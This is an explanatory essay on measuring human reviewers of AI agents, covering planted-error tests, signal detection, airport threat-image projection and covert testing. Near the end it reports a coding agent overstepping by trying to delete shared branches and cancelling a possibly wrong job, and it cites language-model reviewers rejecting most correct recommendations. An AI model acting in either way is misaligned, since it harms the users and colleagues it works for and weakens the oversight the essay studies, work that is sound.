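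In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, Ghanem (2026) argues that organisations should compare the override rate with the machine's measured error rate in this way, and that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is right if the reviewer has seen enough cases. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has only a 3 per cent chance of missing five in a row. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the clerk would meet five errors in about 250 payments, less than two days' work, so a week without an override would be strong evidence that she wasn't reviewing. If the agent erred once in 10,000 payments, she would need more than a year to meet five errors, and a quarter without an override would be almost no evidence of that.

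### Checking what the reviewer approved

To get the detection rate itself, the company has to look at both halves of the log. Checking the 100 stopped payments gives the override accuracy, 80 per cent, and so the number of errors the clerk caught, which is 80. Checking a sample of the approved payments gives an estimate of the number she missed. Then:

d = errors caught ÷ (errors caught + errors missed)

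Suppose the auditors draw 500 of the 9,900 approved payments at random and find six wrong. Scaled up, that is about 119 missed errors. The clerk caught 80, so the detection rate is 80 out of 199, or about 40 per cent. This method uses the agent's real errors instead of invented ones. But because the auditors found only six, the true number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 255, which puts the clerk's detection rate between 24 and 59 per cent. At six minutes for a proper check, the 500 payments would also take an auditor about 50 hours.

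Several recent papers recommend checks of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists auditing a sample of agreements among its remedies for rubber-stamping. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on whether AI saves working time, Lijo (2026) recommends that an independent auditor check finished work for errors without knowing whether the worker used AI.

In a blind re-review of the clerk's work, the company should mix the 100 stopped payments with the 500 approved ones and have one auditor judge all 600 in random order. If the auditor knew that every payment on her list had been approved, she would know the clerk's verdicts even if they were hidden. Having one auditor judge all 600 also holds both groups to the same standard. If an expert confirmed the 80 catches but a hurried colleague found only half of the missed errors, the company would count about 60 misses instead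 of 120 and report a detection rate of 57 per cent instead of 40.

Re-review cannot measure the clerk's detection rate precisely when errors are very rare. Suppose the agent is wrong once in 1,000 payments, so the quarter's 10,000 payments include ten errors, and the clerk catches four. The other six are among the nearly 10,000 approved payments, and a sample of 500 has about a three in four chance of containing none of them. If the auditors find none, up to 0.6 per cent of the approved payments, or 60 payments, could still be wrong. The clerk's detection rate could then be anything from about 6 per cent to 100 per cent.

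The auditor's own mistakes make matters worse. If she wrongly marks one good payment in 200 as an error, she will report two or three false errors in the sample, which scales up to about 50 across the quarter. The company would conclude that the clerk had missed nearly every error. It could avoid this by investigating each payment she marked, but the sample would still be too small, and finding the six real errors would mean retracing almost the whole queue. Planted errors have a clear advantage because the auditors decide how many there are.

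### Why stopping good cases has to count

A reviewer can get a perfect planted-error score by rejecting everything. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Beyond Accuracy*, with language models as the reviewers. They asked five models to accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks, with access to review excerpts that exposed every planted error. Half the recommendations were right, and half broke one of the user's requirements.

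The five language models rejected 99.3 per cent of the planted errors when they saw only the recommendation, and 100 per cent when the assistant also gave its most detailed account of its checks. But one model also rejected 58 per cent of the correct recommendations when it saw only the recommendation, rising to 96 per cent as the accounts grew more detailed. A test made up entirely of planted errors would have given that model a nearly perfect score. These results don't show that people behave the same way, but a test of human reviewers would have the same scoring problem.

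Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as watching a radar screen, deals with this by separating sensitivity from response bias. *Sensitivity* is how well a reviewer tells wrong cases from correct ones, and researchers measure it with *d′*, as they do for airport screeners. *Response bias* is how readily the reviewer says "wrong" when unsure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a framework for studying people who oversee AI, since training, workload or screen design could change either one.

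Consider two reviewers. One is suspicious, catching 90 per cent of the errors but also stopping 40 per cent of the good cases. The other is selective, and catches 80 per cent while stopping 2 per cent. Using the bell-curve positions from the formula for d′:

- the suspicious reviewer: 1.28 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.5
- the selective reviewer: 0.84 − (−2.05) ≈ 2.9

The selective reviewer is much better at telling wrong payments from good ones, even though she catches fewer errors. In a queue of 10,000 payments with 200 wrong ones, the suspicious reviewer catches 180 errors and delays 3,920 good payments, while the selective one catches 160 and delays 196. The suspicious reviewer therefore catches 20 more errors but delays over 3,700 more good payments.

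Even the selective reviewer may do harm where a wrong override is as bad as a wrong approval, as it can be for a benefit claim. Without review, 200 of the 10,000 decisions would be wrong. The selective reviewer lets 40 errors through and reverses 196 good decisions, which leaves 236 wrong. The clerk, who catches only 40 per cent of the errors, leaves 120 and adds 20, for a total of 140. A reviewer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if she corrects more than she spoils, so her override accuracy must be above 50 per cent. The selective reviewer's is 45 per cent and the clerk's is 80 per cent. For payments, the selective reviewer could still be the better choice, because a delayed invoice usually costs far less than money sent to a fraudster.

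The formula for d′ gives infinity for someone who catches every planted error, so researchers adjust perfect scores slightly before using it. The formula also uses the false override rate, which takes little work to find because all the good payments the clerk stopped are among her 100 overrides.

Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and their first precondition is that the overseer can detect the relevant cues. Without the delivery note, the clerk's d′ for undelivered goods would be close to zero however carefully she checked the invoices. Asking her to be more vigilant would only change her bias, and she would stop more genuine invoices as well as more false ones.

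Unfairness is harder to score because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a recruiter overrides the software to invite more women to interview. Her override may correct an error if the standard requires equal invitation rates for men and women, but it may be a mistake if the standard requires equal treatment for candidates with equal scores. Two auditors using different standards could get opposite results from the same log.

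### How many planted errors it takes

A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. If a reviewer catches all of *k* planted errors, the highest miss rate that the result still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3 ÷ k

If reviewers catch all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be nearly 5 per cent. Lijo applies the same formula to AI drafts. In his example, a worker who wants to stop checking drafts must first be confident that fewer than 0.85 per cent are defective, which requires auditing 352 drafts without finding a fault.

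Planting 60 errors would take about three and a half months at the rate of 50 a quarter that the company is considering. Showing that the clerk misses fewer than 1 per cent would take 299 errors, all caught, over 18 months. Requiring reviewers to catch every error would also be unfair to good ones. Someone who catches 95 per cent of planted errors has less than a one in 20 chance of catching 60 in a row, and someone who catches 99 per cent would fail almost half the time.

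Most reviewers will miss some, and then the score has a range on both sides. These are the ranges for a clerk who catches 90 per cent of what the auditors plant:

| Planted errors caught | Detection rates consistent with the score | Time at 50 planted errors a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 5 weeks |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | 3 months |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 6 months |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | 1 year |

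After five weeks, the company couldn't tell whether its clerk missed nearly a third of errors or almost none. Halving the width of the range of plausible catch rates takes roughly four times as many planted errors. If one clerk really catches 90 per cent of errors and another catches 80, the company would need about 200 planted errors for each of them, a year's worth, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

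The test gives a useful answer soonest when a rough estimate will do. Our clerk caught 20 of 50 planted errors, which is consistent with a detection rate between 28 and 54 per cent. That range is wide, but no employer would be satisfied with any rate in it, so one quarter of testing is enough to establish that she needs help.

It takes much longer to assess a reviewer who handles fewer cases. At the same rate of one planted error in 200 claims, a benefits officer who decides 20 claims a day would receive about two planted errors a month and need nearly two and a half years to reach 60. Planting one in 20 would cut that to three months, but he would come to expect errors far more often than they occur in real claims.

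Pooling scores gives a fairly precise figure for the department faster, because ten clerks would produce 500 results a quarter. But if nine of them catch 90 per cent of errors and the tenth catches 10 per cent, the department's average is still 82 per cent, and nobody could tell from it that one clerk misses most errors. Splitting one clerk's results by type of fault makes the figures less precise. With 50 errors spread over four types, each type gets about 12, and catching nine out of 12 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 47 to 91 per cent.

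The company may not get a full year of comparable scores, because it will probably update the agent. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) found that people's ability to spot a system's false matches varied significantly between algorithms, even those with comparable error rates. A detection rate therefore measures a person's performance with a particular system. Twelve months of scores could describe the clerk's work with software the company has already replaced, so it should record the date of each update and compare her results before and after it.

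### Harlan Mills's estimate

Software engineers had the same problem estimating how many faults were left in a program after testing. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested planting errors in the program and making the same calculation that produced the estimate of 200 wrong payments.

Suppose Mills plants 40 errors and the tester finds 30 of them, along with 15 real errors. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the program had:

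15 ÷ (30 ÷ 40) = 20 real errors

About five real errors are therefore still in the program. But a tester who catches 30 of 40 planted errors could have a true detection rate of 60 to 86 per cent, so the program could have had about 17 to 25 real errors in total. At the company, the clerk's detection rate could be 28 to 54 per cent, so the agent made somewhere between 150 and 290 errors.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, shows how much a single find can change the estimate. In its example, a program has 80 real errors and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 of the 100. If five of the 25 are planted, the formula correctly gives 80 real errors. If six are planted, it gives 63, and if four are, it gives 105. Planting more errors makes each find matter less, as the company's own figures show. If the clerk had caught 21 of the 50 planted invoices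 and the same 80 real errors, the estimate would have been 190.

The report also describes a variant by M. Hyman that needs no planted errors. Two people search the same program separately, and one person's list takes the place of the planted errors. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by tagging one catch, returning it to the water and counting the tags in the next. Suppose a colleague checks all the clerk's payments without seeing her verdicts and finds 100 wrong ones, 40 of which the clerk had also stopped. The clerk caught 40 per cent of the colleague's list, and dividing her 80 catches by 0.4 gives 200 errors again.

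Neither clerk has to be perfect, but each must be as likely to catch an error the other missed as one the other caught. In practice, both will tend to catch the obvious errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low. If the two clerks had 60 errors in common, the company would estimate a total of only 133.

The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling" and warns against trusting the results much, though it still considers them better than a guess. It suggests making several estimates in different ways. The company can make two: about 200 errors from the planted invoices, and about 199 from re-reviewing a sample of approved payments. They agree so closely partly by luck, since the range around each is wide. But if the planted invoices had given an estimate of 90 errors and the re-review 200, the company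 would have good reason to suspect that its planted invoices were too easy to catch.

### Which figures recent papers ask for

The recent proposals differ mainly in how much an organisation has to find out before it can calculate anything:

| Figure | Who proposes it | What the organisation must find out | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate against system error rate | Ghanem | The system's error rate, from an independent check | Whether a reviewer with an adequate rate catches anything |
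| Errors among approved cases | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*; Lijo | The right answer for a sample of approved cases | Nearly everything, if errors are very rare |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Ghanem | Nothing, since the auditors chose the errors | How many good cases the reviewer stops |
| False alarms on correct work | Chen and colleagues | The right answer for each case the reviewer stopped | How many errors she misses |

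Ghanem's list is the most complete. It also includes the share of planted errors a reviewer catches without the machine, and how often a judgment she records beforehand differs from the machine's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental workload and recovery afterwards. The quality of the intervention matters because every figure in the table credits a clerk with a catch even if she replaces one wrong amount with another. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* would add reviews of individual cases, which would reveal such mistakes.

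None of these papers specifies what detection rate is good enough, and Lijo's model of checking gives a reason to doubt that a single figure would work. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. To minimise the total time spent, a worker should not check at all when fewer than 0.85 per cent of the drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, she should check just enough to let through errors in 0.85 per cent of all drafts, whatever the system's error rate.

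A sensible reviewer's detection rate therefore falls as the system improves. By Lijo's figures, she should catch about 92 per cent of the errors if one draft in ten is wrong, 58 per cent if one in 50 is, and 15 per cent if one in 100 is. The company's agent gets one payment in 50 wrong, so the clerk's 40 per cent detection rate is low by this standard, though not absurdly so. An employer who demanded 90 per cent from her would be asking for more checking than those costs justify.

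The conclusion depends heavily on whose costs go into the model. If the employer counted only 60 minutes for each error, because suppliers or customers bore the rest, the threshold would rise from 0.85 to 10 per cent. A clerk who followed the model would then approve everything from an agent that got one payment in 12 wrong. In decisions about benefits or jobs, most of the harm from a mistake falls on the applicant, so an organisation that sets the standard by its own costs will check far too little.

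Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting system made errors ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none. The experiment involved one AI model and no people. Still, the company could easily tell its clerk that the agent gets one payment in 50 wrong, which would be especially useful if she has heard only the sales team's figure.

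## Whether catching planted errors predicts catching real ones

The company's estimate of 200 wrong payments assumes that its clerk is as likely to catch a real error as a planted one. She caught 40 per cent of the planted invoices. If she catches only 25 per cent of the agent's own errors, the 80 she stopped imply 320 wrong payments, of which 240 went out. If she catches 60 per cent, there were about 133, of which about 53 went out. The company would act very differently if 240 wrong payments had gone out than if 53 had, so it needs some idea of whether its test overstates how many real errors she catches.

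Most of the evidence comes from airports, which have experience planting threats, and from laboratory experiments in which people search a screen for rare targets.

### How artificial the planted cases look

A screener who notices that an image looks fake can report a threat without recognising the bomb in it. Bassetti, who observed and interviewed airport staff, found that this sometimes happens. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied how many TIP images look wrong. They first interviewed nine screeners. Five had noticed that the software sometimes positions a threat badly, so that a bomb seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or floats at 45 degrees when everything around it lies flat. Four mentioned images without such faults that showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small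 purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

The researchers then asked 51 other screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of its TIP images, with at least 12 people rating each one. By their ratings, 24 per cent of the images had positioning faults, 26 per cent showed implausible scenes, and 34 per cent had at least one of these problems. The share with at least one problem was 65 per cent when the threat was on loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when it was inside a bag.

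A fault in a planted threat affects the score only if it helps screeners find the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*) tested this with the same 600 images and 83 new screeners, showing each image with its threat to some screeners and without it to others. Threats that seemed to pass through another object were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to find the threat before she can see that its position is impossible. Threats lying at an odd angle were found about 6.5 percentage points more often. Only about one image in six had that fault, so removing it would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

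The choice of bag distorted the score far more than visual flaws in the images did. When the researchers left out the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. An airport could therefore remove every visual flaw from its images and still overstate its screeners' ability by planting the threats in simple bags.

These estimates have limits. They come from an analysis of existing images, so they depend on assumptions about which features caused which, and the machines showed each bag from only one side. The raters could report only faults they consciously noticed, and few screeners have ever seen a real bomb on an X-ray.

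Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest that the software should project more threats into bags of medium or high complexity, where only 6 per cent of the images had a positioning fault. The software should still put some threats in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking there. Where screeners can't see the passengers' bags, an airport can use complete images checked in advance.

In a test using invoices, a date in the wrong format might reveal that an error was planted, and a £90,000 bill for printer paper might be too obvious to miss. Auditors can easily fix the first problem by copying real documents. The second is harder because they have to know where real errors tend to go unnoticed.

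### Easy errors and hard ones

Planted errors that look equally genuine can differ greatly in how hard they are to find. *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) analysed 16,329 TIP records from about 700 screeners at a large European airport to identify which image features made screeners miss the threat.

Detection depended most on how hard the threat was to recognise from the angle shown, followed by how much other objects covered it. Dense areas that X-rays could not penetrate made a small difference. Clutter and bag size made no measurable difference, although the researchers wondered whether their formula for clutter was good enough. They kept the hit rates confidential, so the study gives the order of these effects but not how many threats each one caused screeners to miss.

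The software had also probably dropped some projections, particularly those into small bags. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test in which 200 screeners at five European sites inspected 1,024 bags, once with a threat and once without. The results were similar. The five image features together had a correlation of 0.77 with how well screeners detected the threats, so whoever picks the images largely determines the scores. Hours of computer-based training had a correlation of 0.63 with detection, and training helped most with bombs and awkward angles.

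The company could have the same trouble with its 50 planted invoices. Suppose that 25 were easy, such as exact duplicates, and 25 were hard, such as a wrong unit price on the fourth page. The clerk caught 17 of the easy ones and three of the hard ones, which makes 20 in all. Her score on real errors depends on how many of them are hard:

| Share of the agent's real errors that are hard | Clerk's detection rate on real errors | Wrong payments implied by the 80 she stopped |
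|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 141 |
| 50% | 40% | 200 |
| 80% | 23% | 345 |

The auditors can correct for this by scoring the clerk separately on easy and hard planted errors, then weighting the two scores by how common each kind is among real errors. But those proportions are hard to estimate. The 80 errors the clerk stopped will include too many easy ones, and the six missed errors in the sample of approved payments are too few to give a reliable estimate.

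Fraud makes the mix even harder to pin down. Schwaninger and colleagues say that it is not always clear how TIP scores relate to threats deliberately hidden in a difficult bag. Unlike the agent's ordinary mistakes, fraud is aimed at the clerk's weak points. If a fraudster learns that she never checks delivery notes for amounts under £500, he will send invoices for £480. Her average score on planted errors would hardly reflect this weakness unless the auditors had looked for it too.

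### When errors are rare

The comparison also has to allow for the prevalence effect, because planting errors makes errors more common. In the best-known demonstration of the effect, which Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people did an artificial baggage-screening task. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that participants missed was four times as high when 1 per cent of the images contained a target as when half did.

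Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not consistently change. The size of the shift is less certain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and the researchers could not obtain usable data for more than half of the qualifying results.

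Most of the studies tested rates between 2 and 5 per cent. The company's agent, which is wrong 2 per cent of the time, falls in that range. The rate in breast screening is lower, at three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

At that error rate, 50 planted invoices a quarter are probably too few to change how the clerk works. But if the agent made only one mistake in 10,000 payments, the auditors would raise the number of errors from one a quarter to 51. Her score would then be weak evidence of how she works without the programme, though it might be a fair guide to how she works while it lasts.

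Experiments on inserted targets suggest that even this is true only for the kinds of error that the auditors plant. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people spotted more rare tools when they often saw other tools, but that a water bottle in 44 per cent of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with simpler material in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched displays of letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10 per cent of the ordinary displays. In one part of the experiment, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and compared how many targets the students found in the ordinary displays with and without them.

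The extra displays helped students find only the kind of target they contained. When all 50 had a T, students found more of the rare Ts but no more of the rare Os than before. The more often a letter appeared in the extra displays, the better students became at finding it. In a third experiment, an eye tracker showed that students looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often. In a fourth, the benefit did not depend on telling students whether they had been right, which suggests that it came mainly from expecting more targets.

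If the auditors plant only duplicates, the clerk will probably learn to look for duplicates. Her score will rise and she will catch more real duplicates, but she may be no better at noticing a changed bank account. This evidence comes from students searching for letters, which is very different from an accounts clerk's work, and Becker and colleagues say it remains open whether planting varied weapons would help people find weapons in general. Planting every important kind of error is still the safer choice.

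Extra targets can also make people report more things that aren't there. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using a screening service's time, with letters in one experiment and simulated tumours in another. In one arrangement, two people checked every image and a third settled disagreements, as in breast screening in Victoria, Australia. In the other, one person checked each image, and the time saved was used for planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. Chen and Howe had hoped that the planted targets would make people better at telling tumours from harmless marks. In the experiment with simulated tumours, correct detections and false alarms both rose, but people's ability to tell the two apart stayed about the same. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

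False alarms stayed rare in the letter experiments of Becker and colleagues, probably because an L is hard to mistake for a T. Errors in invoices seem more like the tumours, which are easier to confuse with something harmless. A clerk who has just missed a planted error may start to doubt real invoices with harmless oddities, and her detection rate would rise without any gain in skill.

The company's feedback could also affect how the clerk works. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every trial, since nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. TIP avoids most of this, and so would the company's programme, because the clerk gets a message only after a planted error or a stopped payment. A nightly list showing that 157 of her 160 verdicts were right would recreate the problem.

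### Projected images and undercover tests

Airports can check TIP scores against covert tests, in which somebody carries a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, as a passenger might, without the screeners knowing in advance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, compared the two at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They used the 1,184 covert tests in which the item was in the baggage. For each test, they calculated the share of projected threats the screener detected in the six months before and after.

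Screeners with better TIP scores did better in the covert tests. For each increase of one standard deviation in the TIP score, the odds of finding the item rose by nearly half. According to Buser and colleagues, an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, from 2017, found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

An increase of nearly half in the odds is harder to picture than a change in the chance of success, which one can calculate from the published model. These are the estimated chances of finding a gun at the airport's baseline checkpoint, for screeners one standard deviation below and above the average TIP score:

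| Difficulty of the covert test | Low TIP score | Average TIP score | High TIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 76% | 82% | 87% |
| Medium | 51% | 61% | 69% |
| Hardest | 27% | 35% | 44% |

Screeners with higher TIP scores were more likely to pass in every row of the table, but the difficulty of the test matters more. A low-scoring screener is more likely to pass an easy test than a high-scoring screener is to pass a medium one. The table may exaggerate the importance of difficulty, because the airport's staff reassessed each test's difficulty after they knew the result and may have judged a test harder because the screener failed it.

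TIP also overstated how many items the screeners would find. They found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, while their TIP scores were higher and rose to around 90 per cent over the four years. At that level they missed about one projected item in ten, compared with about one covert item in five. An airport that used its TIP score to estimate how many real weapons got through would have arrived at about half the true number. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90 per cent on TIP to find 90 per cent of real threats, though they consider the scores good enough for comparing screeners or tracking them over time.

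The most alarming figure for covert tests comes from the United States. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95 per cent, apparently from undercover tests reported in the press in 2015, in which testers got most of their banned items through. This figure doesn't show that American TIP scores were worthless. Becker and colleagues note that the scores are classified, so outsiders can't compare them with the covert results. A covert test can also involve a body scan, a pat-down or a search of the bag by hand, whereas TIP measures only how well screeners inspect X-ray images. A checkpoint could therefore fail a covert test because one screener missed a bomb under somebody's clothes, even if the screener at the X-ray machine recognised every threat on her screen.

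A covert test is itself a kind of planted error. The item is real, but the quality-control staff choose it and decide where to hide it, and they may not think like a terrorist. Airports have to settle for such tests because they see almost no real bombs. The company has about 200 real errors a quarter, so it can compare its planted invoices with those.

### Once the score has consequences

A test that predicts real performance well can become a poor predictor once people have something to gain from the result. Under EU rules, a screener whose TIP score falls below a set level must get more training and pass another test before returning to the X-ray screen. Buser and colleagues add that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. These consequences are reasonable, but they give everybody involved a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest.

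Screeners could learn to recognize the planted images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a typical screener saw about 690 projected threats a year, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. The libraries showed every item from four angles, so a screener saw each item more than once a year on average, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Scores rose throughout the study, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise was due to experience, training, better recruitment or familiarity with the images.

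Whatever the reason, the rise in scores made the test less useful. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups. By the eighth half-year, reaching 0.7 took 189 images because nearly everyone was doing well. A decision to send somebody for retraining calls for a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching 0.9 in the last half-year would have taken 728 images per screener, more than anyone saw. An airport that relied on such scores could easily retrain the wrong people. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

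Reviewers can also raise their scores by becoming more suspicious. If the company told its clerk to catch at least 80 per cent of the planted errors, she could reach that target with the same d′ by stopping about 370 good payments a quarter instead of 20. Any reward or penalty should therefore also depend on her false override rate.

Managers have the same temptation and more power to act on it. The misuse of supervisors' passwords at American airports is the clearest documented case of tampering. An employer could also plant obvious errors or schedule them for the quietest day of the week. Either would be hard to detect from the score alone, so the outside auditors should keep every planted case and record when it appeared.

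An override quota would be cruder, because the clerk could meet it by stopping harmless invoices. Her planted-error score might even rise a little, since some of those stops would hit a planted case by chance. Pressure not to override does as much damage. In the Polish job centres whose managers discouraged corrections, a planted-error test would have measured the staff's obedience as well as their judgment.

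### What planting errors costs

The clerk would spend two and a half hours a quarter on planted invoices, but she may lose more time by slowing down on everything else. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students took about 8 per cent longer to decide that a display contained no target when the researchers had added extra targets or a burst of them. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, the time rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds, but planted targets made up a far larger share of the images. If the clerk slowed down by 8 per cent, she would need about 40 minutes more each day, or over 40 hours a quarter.

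Some of that delay is intended, since a clerk who takes longer may be reading more. But she already has 160 invoices to clear in eight hours. If the company doesn't reduce the queue, she will have to make up the 40 minutes somewhere, perhaps by skipping the delivery notes on small invoices. The test would then make her worse at catching real errors.

Staff may resent being tested in secret, but the evidence from airports is more encouraging. Becker and colleagues describe research by Catchpole and colleagues in which screeners said that TIP made their work more engaging, and airports that adopted it detected more threats than those that did not. The airports may differ in other ways, so TIP may not explain the whole difference. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that screeners would find TIP scores more motivating if fewer of the images looked unrealistic. The same seems true of invoices, since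 a clerk who loses her bonus over an error she could not have seen on her screen has good reason to distrust the programme.

Planted cases can also create a danger. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners who meet threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when they see the message that nothing was projected. The message means only that the bag is not a test. The accounts clerk could make the same mistake by reading "this invoice is not a test" as "this invoice is valid" and releasing it. An occasional covert test, with a realistic false invoice sent by post, would remind her that threats don't all come from the auditors' software.

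The worst outcome is a planted error that reaches a real person. The company's safeguards make this unlikely for payments, but mistakes in decisions about people are harder to undo. If an auditor plants a wrong refusal in a real claimant's file and the officer approves it, the claimant may lose a week's benefit before anyone corrects it. Researchers who studied the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County thought it would be unethical to show workers wrong scores on purpose. The objection applies equally to a live test on real families.

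Invented claimants avoid this problem but create a smaller one, because a careful officer might phone the claimant, find that the number doesn't work and recognise the test. The auditors could staff the phone line, or count the call as a catch, as they would for the clerk.

### What would show that the score carries over

The company can check most of this itself. It could start by giving an outside accountant 20 planted errors and 20 real ones, in random order, and asking her which are which. By guessing, she would get about 20 of the 40 right. If she got 27 or more, that would be unlikely to be luck, and the planted invoices would need more work before anyone relied on the clerk's score.

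The planted errors also need the same mix of easy and hard as the agent's real mistakes. When the auditors find a real error of a kind they have never planted, they should add it to the set and stop treating the old score as a measure of how well reviewers catch that kind.

The most direct check is to compare the clerk's score on planted errors with her performance on real ones. The company has done this once, and the planted invoices and the blind re-review both gave about 40 per cent. But the range around the re-review figure is wide enough that the two rates could differ by as much as the TIP and covert test results did at the European airport. Pooling several quarters of data would narrow the range, as long as the agent had not changed in the meantime.

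To rank its clerks by their scores, the company needs evidence that those who catch more planted errors also catch more real ones. With ten clerks, the correlation between the two measures would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Even in the airport study, which had several hundred screeners and over a thousand covert tests, the TIP score predicted covert test results only moderately well. A firm with ten clerks would do better to use the scores to choose whose work to check more closely than to cut anyone's pay.

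Finally, the company should find out whether the clerk performs as well when it plants fewer errors. For a quarter, the auditors could plant half as many errors, or none, without telling her, and re-review the same number of approved payments as before. A sample of 500 would reveal a collapse in her detection rate but not a fall from 40 to 35 per cent. If her rate did collapse, her earlier score would still be accurate for the months when the auditors were planting errors, and the company would have to keep planting them for as long as it relied on her.

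## Reviewing the actions of AI agents

The clerk sees each payment once, after the agent has finished with it, and the documents on her screen are enough to check it. Many people who supervise AI agents have a harder job, because the agent stops mid-task to ask permission for its next step or hands over several hundred lines of code that nobody has read.

### One step at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user reads the command in a prompt and allows or refuses it. Programmers may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, often while concentrating on something else.

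Each prompt shows one command, but whether the command is right can depend on everything that came before it. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal log of cases where the agent overstepped. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. The command would have been fine if the user had meant the server, but he may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

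The accounts department would have the same problem if its agent asked for approval at every step. Suppose an invoice arrives from Harlow & Sons, and the agent opens the record for Harlow Ltd and proposes to pay the invoiced amount into the account on that record. The payment prompt looks right because the amount matches the invoice and the account number matches the record. The mistake was opening the wrong record, a step that seemed too trivial to check.

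Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. The clerk would see the invoice and the wrong record side by side. This works better for drafts than for deletions, which take effect immediately.

### Approving 97 per cent of prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article reported 93 per cent. Anthropic does not explain the rise, which could come from a better agent, less careful users or a different way of counting.

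People can reasonably read a low override rate as good news here, because most of the commands are probably routine, as Anthropic accepts. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9 per cent. Users who refuse 3 per cent must then be refusing many commands for other reasons, such as wanting the work done differently.

Anthropic leans towards the other reading. Its users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to disagree, and the company takes the contrast with command prompts as a sign that many users approve those prompts by reflex. This is some evidence, but a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a command that runs some tests.

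The 97 per cent also leaves out people who have stopped reviewing. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users had therefore chosen for themselves which cases to review.

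### The company that doubled its pull requests

Programmers usually submit code as a *pull request*, a proposal to change the shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

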